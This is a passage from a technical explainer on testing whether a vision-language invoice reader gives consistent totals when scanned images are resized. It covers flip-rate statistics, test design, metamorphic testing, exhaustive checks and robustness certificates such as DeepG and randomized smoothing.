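The narrow question in clause 1 makes equality easy to check, which it would not be for a free description of the invoice.

Clause 2 refers to digit height because page size alone doesn't determine whether the total is readable. In a 300-dpi scan of an A4 page, 2480 × 3508 pixels, digits in 10-point type are about 29 pixels tall. They shrink to 10 pixels when the page is reduced to about 850 × 1200 pixels. Testers have to measure the height after the service resizes the image. Under Anthropic's published resizing rule, the digits in the full-size scan would be reduced to about 19 pixels before a current Claude model received it.

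The 10-pixel minimum is roughly twice the height at which the models tested by Vohra and Xu could read half of the printed codes.

Clause 3 includes several resampling kernels because customers' scanners and phone apps may have resized an invoice before upload. It excludes nearest-neighbour resampling, which can delete the thin strokes of a digit, so the requirement does not cover invoices already shrunk that way.

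The accuracy floor is necessary because a system could give the same wrong total at every size. The 98% figure is a business decision, and a company that pays invoices automatically would probably want a higher one.

The 1% limit on flips is strict compared with published results. When Rosenfeld and colleagues shrank images to 90% of their width and height, Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed 10% of its answers about documents and 16% of its answers about text in photographs. That model dates from early 2025, and nobody appears to have published the same test for models from late 2026.

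Attacks need a separate clause because a low failure rate on ordinary invoices gives little protection against someone looking for failures. If one image in 300 fooled the system, an attacker who tried 1,000 independent images would have a 96% chance of finding at least one that worked. The 1% limit in clause 8 applies only to the attacks tested, so the test report has to state how the attackers made their images and how many attempts they had.

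### Building the test images

The test needs about 1,050 invoices, each from a different supplier, with totals that two people have checked. For every invoice, testers make copies with digits 24, 19, 15, 12 and 10 pixels tall, using each of the three kernels. They also make two copies below the minimum, with digits 5 and 2 pixels tall. They save every copy losslessly so that only the resize changes the picture.

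An evenly spaced list of sizes can miss the points where a small resize changes the tiling or token grid. For an open model, testers can find these points by running the preprocessing code at every page size. For a commercial service, they can look for jumps in the reported token count. If a model rounds each side to a multiple of 28 pixels, as Qwen2.5-VL does, shrinking an A4 page until its digits go from 29 pixels to 10 changes the grid about 140 times.

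Testers randomly assign one of these switching points to each invoice. They then make one pair of copies that crosses that point and a nearby control pair that doesn't, as Lin and colleagues did, to find out whether the switch causes extra flips.

Together with two runs on the original, this comes to 23 requests per invoice and 24,150 in total. Sent one after another at three seconds each, they would take about 20 hours.

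### Randomness and related images

The two runs on the original image measure how often the answer changes when the image doesn't. Suppose that 4% of answers differ between these runs, and 5% differ between the original and a smaller copy. Resizing then adds only about one percentage point to the rate of changed answers.

The system would still fail clause 7, because a customer who receives two different totals has the same problem whatever caused the difference. The developer can use the repeat runs to work out what to fix. If each run independently has a 95% chance of giving the usual answer, two runs will disagree almost 10% of the time. Comparing majority answers, each taken from five runs, reduces this to about 0.2% but requires five times the computation. Testers should use majority answers only if the product does too.

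A test with 20 copies of each of 300 invoices produces 6,000 comparisons, but those from the same invoice are not independent, because an unusual font can affect all 20. Lin and colleagues dealt with this by resampling whole source images when they calculated confidence intervals. The software draws source images at random with replacement, keeps all the results for each one together, recalculates the flip rate, and repeats the process many times.

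This method fails when a test finds no flips, because every resample also contains none and the interval has zero width. An exact calculation that counts each invoice once avoids the problem.

Suppliers matter for the same reason. With *m* invoices per supplier and a correlation *ρ* between their results, the effective number of invoices is the actual number divided by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

If 1,050 invoices came from 105 suppliers, ten each, with a correlation of 0.5 between invoices from the same supplier, they would provide only as much information as 191 independent ones.

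### How many flips can a test allow?

If the true flip rate is *p*, the chance of finding no flips in *n* independent invoices is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing no flips is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a test of 300 independent invoice images finds no flips, the upper limit on the flip rate is 0.99% with 95% confidence. For *n* images with no flips, the limit is approximately 3/*n*. A larger test can allow some flips and still show that the rate is below about 1%.

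| Flips found | Invoices needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 5 | 1,049 |

The smallest test, which uses 300 invoices and allows no flips, would often reject a good system. Suppose the true flip rate is 0.1% for each of the 15 combinations of size and kernel, and the results are independent. The system would pass any one combination 74% of the time, but it would pass all 15 only about 1% of the time. With 1,050 invoices and up to five flips allowed per combination, it would pass all 15 about 99% of the time.

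The same calculation applies to the accuracy floor. To show 98% accuracy with 95% confidence on 1,050 invoices, a system can make at most 13 errors at any one size. Schild and de Melo recommend at least 75 correctly answered and 75 incorrectly answered examples for their stability metrics. That may be enough to compare models, but zero flips in 75 images only shows that the flip rate is below 3.9%.

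### Why the average is not enough

Suppose that a system produces these results with one kernel.

| Digit height | Flips in 1,050 invoices | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 24 px | 1 | 0.1% |
| 19 px | 0 | 0% |
| 15 px | 40 | 3.8% |
| 12 px | 2 | 0.2% |
| 10 px | 1 | 0.1% |
| Average | | 0.8% |

The average is below 1%, but a customer whose scanner always produces 15-pixel digits would see nearly four times the permitted rate. Clause 7 therefore applies to each size and kernel separately.

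Saxena and colleagues report the worst loss of accuracy as well as the average, because a few distortion settings can account for most of the risk. They also count how many of their 133 settings lower a model's accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value. For InternVL3.5-4B on MMBench, the count was 13.

Averages can also hide how many images are affected. In experiments by Rosenfeld and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its answer for about 9% of altered inputs, averaged over three benchmarks. But it changed its answer at least once for 36% of the images across the 27 alterations, which included shifts, rotations and distracting text as well as resizes. The 3% limit in clause 7 covers this kind of failure.

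The order of correct and wrong answers across image sizes can help developers find the cause of an inconsistency. Schild and de Melo enlarged their images, and they associate a switch from correct to wrong answers above some size with lost detail, because the software shrinks any image that exceeds the model's token limit. Answers that alternate between correct and wrong as the size changes suggest a problem with how the image is divided into tokens.

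### Searching for failures without labels

Only the accuracy floor has to be tested against the correct totals. The other clauses are tested by comparing the system's answers with one another, which software engineers call metamorphic testing. The method is useful when the right output is unknown or hard to obtain. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, applied it to five models that control robots. They checked how changes to the inputs affected the robot's path and automatically detected several kinds of failure, including unfinished tasks.

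For the invoice reader, a developer could run thousands of unlabelled invoices through the relation checks every time the model changes.

A program can also search for the sizes most likely to cause failures. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) reports that a guided search found more failures than random search did in two older models, CLIP and BLIP. In *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (2023), Wang, Xu and colleagues tested 18 image classifiers by searching for the most damaging combination of image changes such as rotation and scaling. The search took a few seconds per image on average for ResNet50, a common classifier.

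Failures from a guided search are useful for debugging, but they can't be used to estimate the flip rate because the search selects for bad cases.

### Testing every size

Testing every permitted size can find failures that random sampling misses. Pei, Cao and colleagues did this with a tool called VeriVis in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017). A scale factor can take infinitely many values, but pixels have whole-number positions, so many factors produce exactly the same image. VeriVis finds the distinct images and runs the model on each one. If every output is acceptable, the model is "locally safe" for the original image and that range of changes.

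When width and height are scaled separately by factors between 0.99 and 1.01, a 224 × 224 image has up to 244,036 cases to check. Checking them took about 30 minutes per image for VGG-19, an image classifier.

Some failures were rare. Pei and colleagues tested Inception-v3, another classifier with a larger input, on ten images and found an average of 369 label changes per image among up to 788,544 cases. If an image had 369 failures among 788,544 cases, a random sample of 300 cases would have a 13% chance of including at least one failure.

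An invoice page that keeps its proportions can have 1,631 different widths between 850 and 2,480 pixels. With three kernels, testing every width takes 4,893 requests per invoice, or about four hours at three seconds each. If width and height could change separately, each kernel would have about 3.8 million sizes to test, which would take 130 days per kernel if the requests ran one after another.

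An exhaustive check leaves no gaps between sizes, but its result applies only to the invoices, software and model version tested. If the model can give different answers to the same image, a pass shows only that no failure occurred during that run.

### How a scaling certificate works

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated range can alter a model's output for a given image. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunovic, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepG, a method for certifying models against rotation, scaling and combinations of changes.

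As the scale factor *λ* varies, the value of each pixel follows a curve. DeepG samples the curve and fits one straight line below the samples and another above them. The curve could still cross a line between two samples, so DeepG calculates a limit *L* on how fast the gap between them can change. Let *r*(*λ*) be the height of the curve above the lower line. On an interval of width *w* with midpoint *c*,

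*r*(*λ*) ≥ *r*(*c*) − *Lw*/2

If *L* is 1,000 brightness levels per unit of scale and the interval is 0.001 wide, the gap can fall at most half a level below its value at the midpoint. DeepG moves the lines outwards far enough to cover this error, so they hold for every scale factor in the range.

Another program then carries these limits through the network, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the label cannot change.

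Li and colleagues use random noise instead, in the 2021 version of TSS. Their classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and returns the most common label. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise, *p*_A a lower limit on the probability of the winning label, and *p*_B an upper limit on the probability of any other. Then no change smaller than

*R* = (*σ*/2) [Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)]

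can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences.

To cover a range of scales, Li and colleagues run the classifier at many sampled scale factors. They calculate the largest possible distance *M* between any scaled image in the range and the nearest sampled one. If the label is correct at every sample and *M* is less than the smallest *R*, the label is correct for the whole range. They use a second, finer set of samples to help calculate *M*, which doesn't require more runs of the classifier.

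The samples have to be very close together. With brightness measured from 0 to 1, *σ* = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.99 and *p*_B = 0.01, *R* is about 1.16. In a 224 × 224 colour image, that allows a typical change of only 0.8 brightness levels out of 255 per value. For the full invoice scan, the same *R* allows only 0.06 levels. A larger page may tolerate stronger noise, which would partly offset this loss.

### How far certificates reach

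For size changes of up to 30% on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues certified 58.8% of images, while DeepG certified none.

DeepG works better on narrow ranges, and newer software has made it faster. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) reduced the time for a scaling certificate on CIFAR-10 from 248 seconds per image to less than one. The network labelled 79 of 100 images correctly without scaling, and they certified 75 of the 100 for a range of apparently ±1%. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, the network was 26.1% accurate without scaling, and they certified 15.9% of images for a range of apparently ±2%.

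All these results concern image classifiers. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, extended the random-noise method to a model that writes text, LLaVA 1.6. Two differently worded answers may mean the same thing, so a second language model sorts the answers into groups before the software counts them. In the experiments the groups were "harmful" and "harmless". If the sorting model is wrong at most a fraction *ε* of the time, and *q* is the lower limit on the winning group's share, the corrected limit is

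*p* = (*q* − *ε*) / (1 − 2*ε*)

For an invoice reader, simple software could compare the totals, and no sorting model would be necessary.

These certificates covered noise added to the image, not resizing. Computing each certificate with 1,000 noisy copies took about 38 seconds on four A100 graphics processors. Applying the method of Li and colleagues at 500 sampled scale factors would therefore take more than five hours per image.

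*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) certifies how far an image can change in a way described in words before the model's label changes. For example, one model's label for a picture of gyoza stays the same until the change towards "triangular" is 77% complete, then becomes "samosa". The method works for models like CLIP, which compare an image with possible labels. It changes the model's internal representation of the image rather than the pixels, so it doesn't show what happens when software resizes the image.

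No published certificate appears to cover resampling for a vision-language model that writes its answers. Speed is one obstacle. Another is that DeepG and TSS resize the picture on a canvas with a fixed number of pixels, so the number of tiles and tokens never changes. A certificate for the invoice reader would also have to cover every change in tile configuration within the permitted range.

| Method | What a pass establishes | Main gap | Reach today |
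|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The flip rate is probably below a stated limit | Rare failures and attacks | Any model |
| Guided search | The search found no failure | Failures that the search missed | Any model |
| Exhaustive check | No failure at any listed size for the tested images | Other images and later model versions | Any repeatable model, a few images at a time |
| Certificate | No failure anywhere in a continuous range for the tested images | Configuration switches | Mostly small classifiers and narrow ranges |

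The invoice reader's pass or fail result has to be based on random sampling, because it is the only method in the table that estimates a failure rate for new invoices. A developer could also run exhaustive checks on 20 invoices with different layouts. These would take about 98,000 requests, four times as many as the main test, and could reveal failures in a narrow band of sizes that the sampled copies missed.
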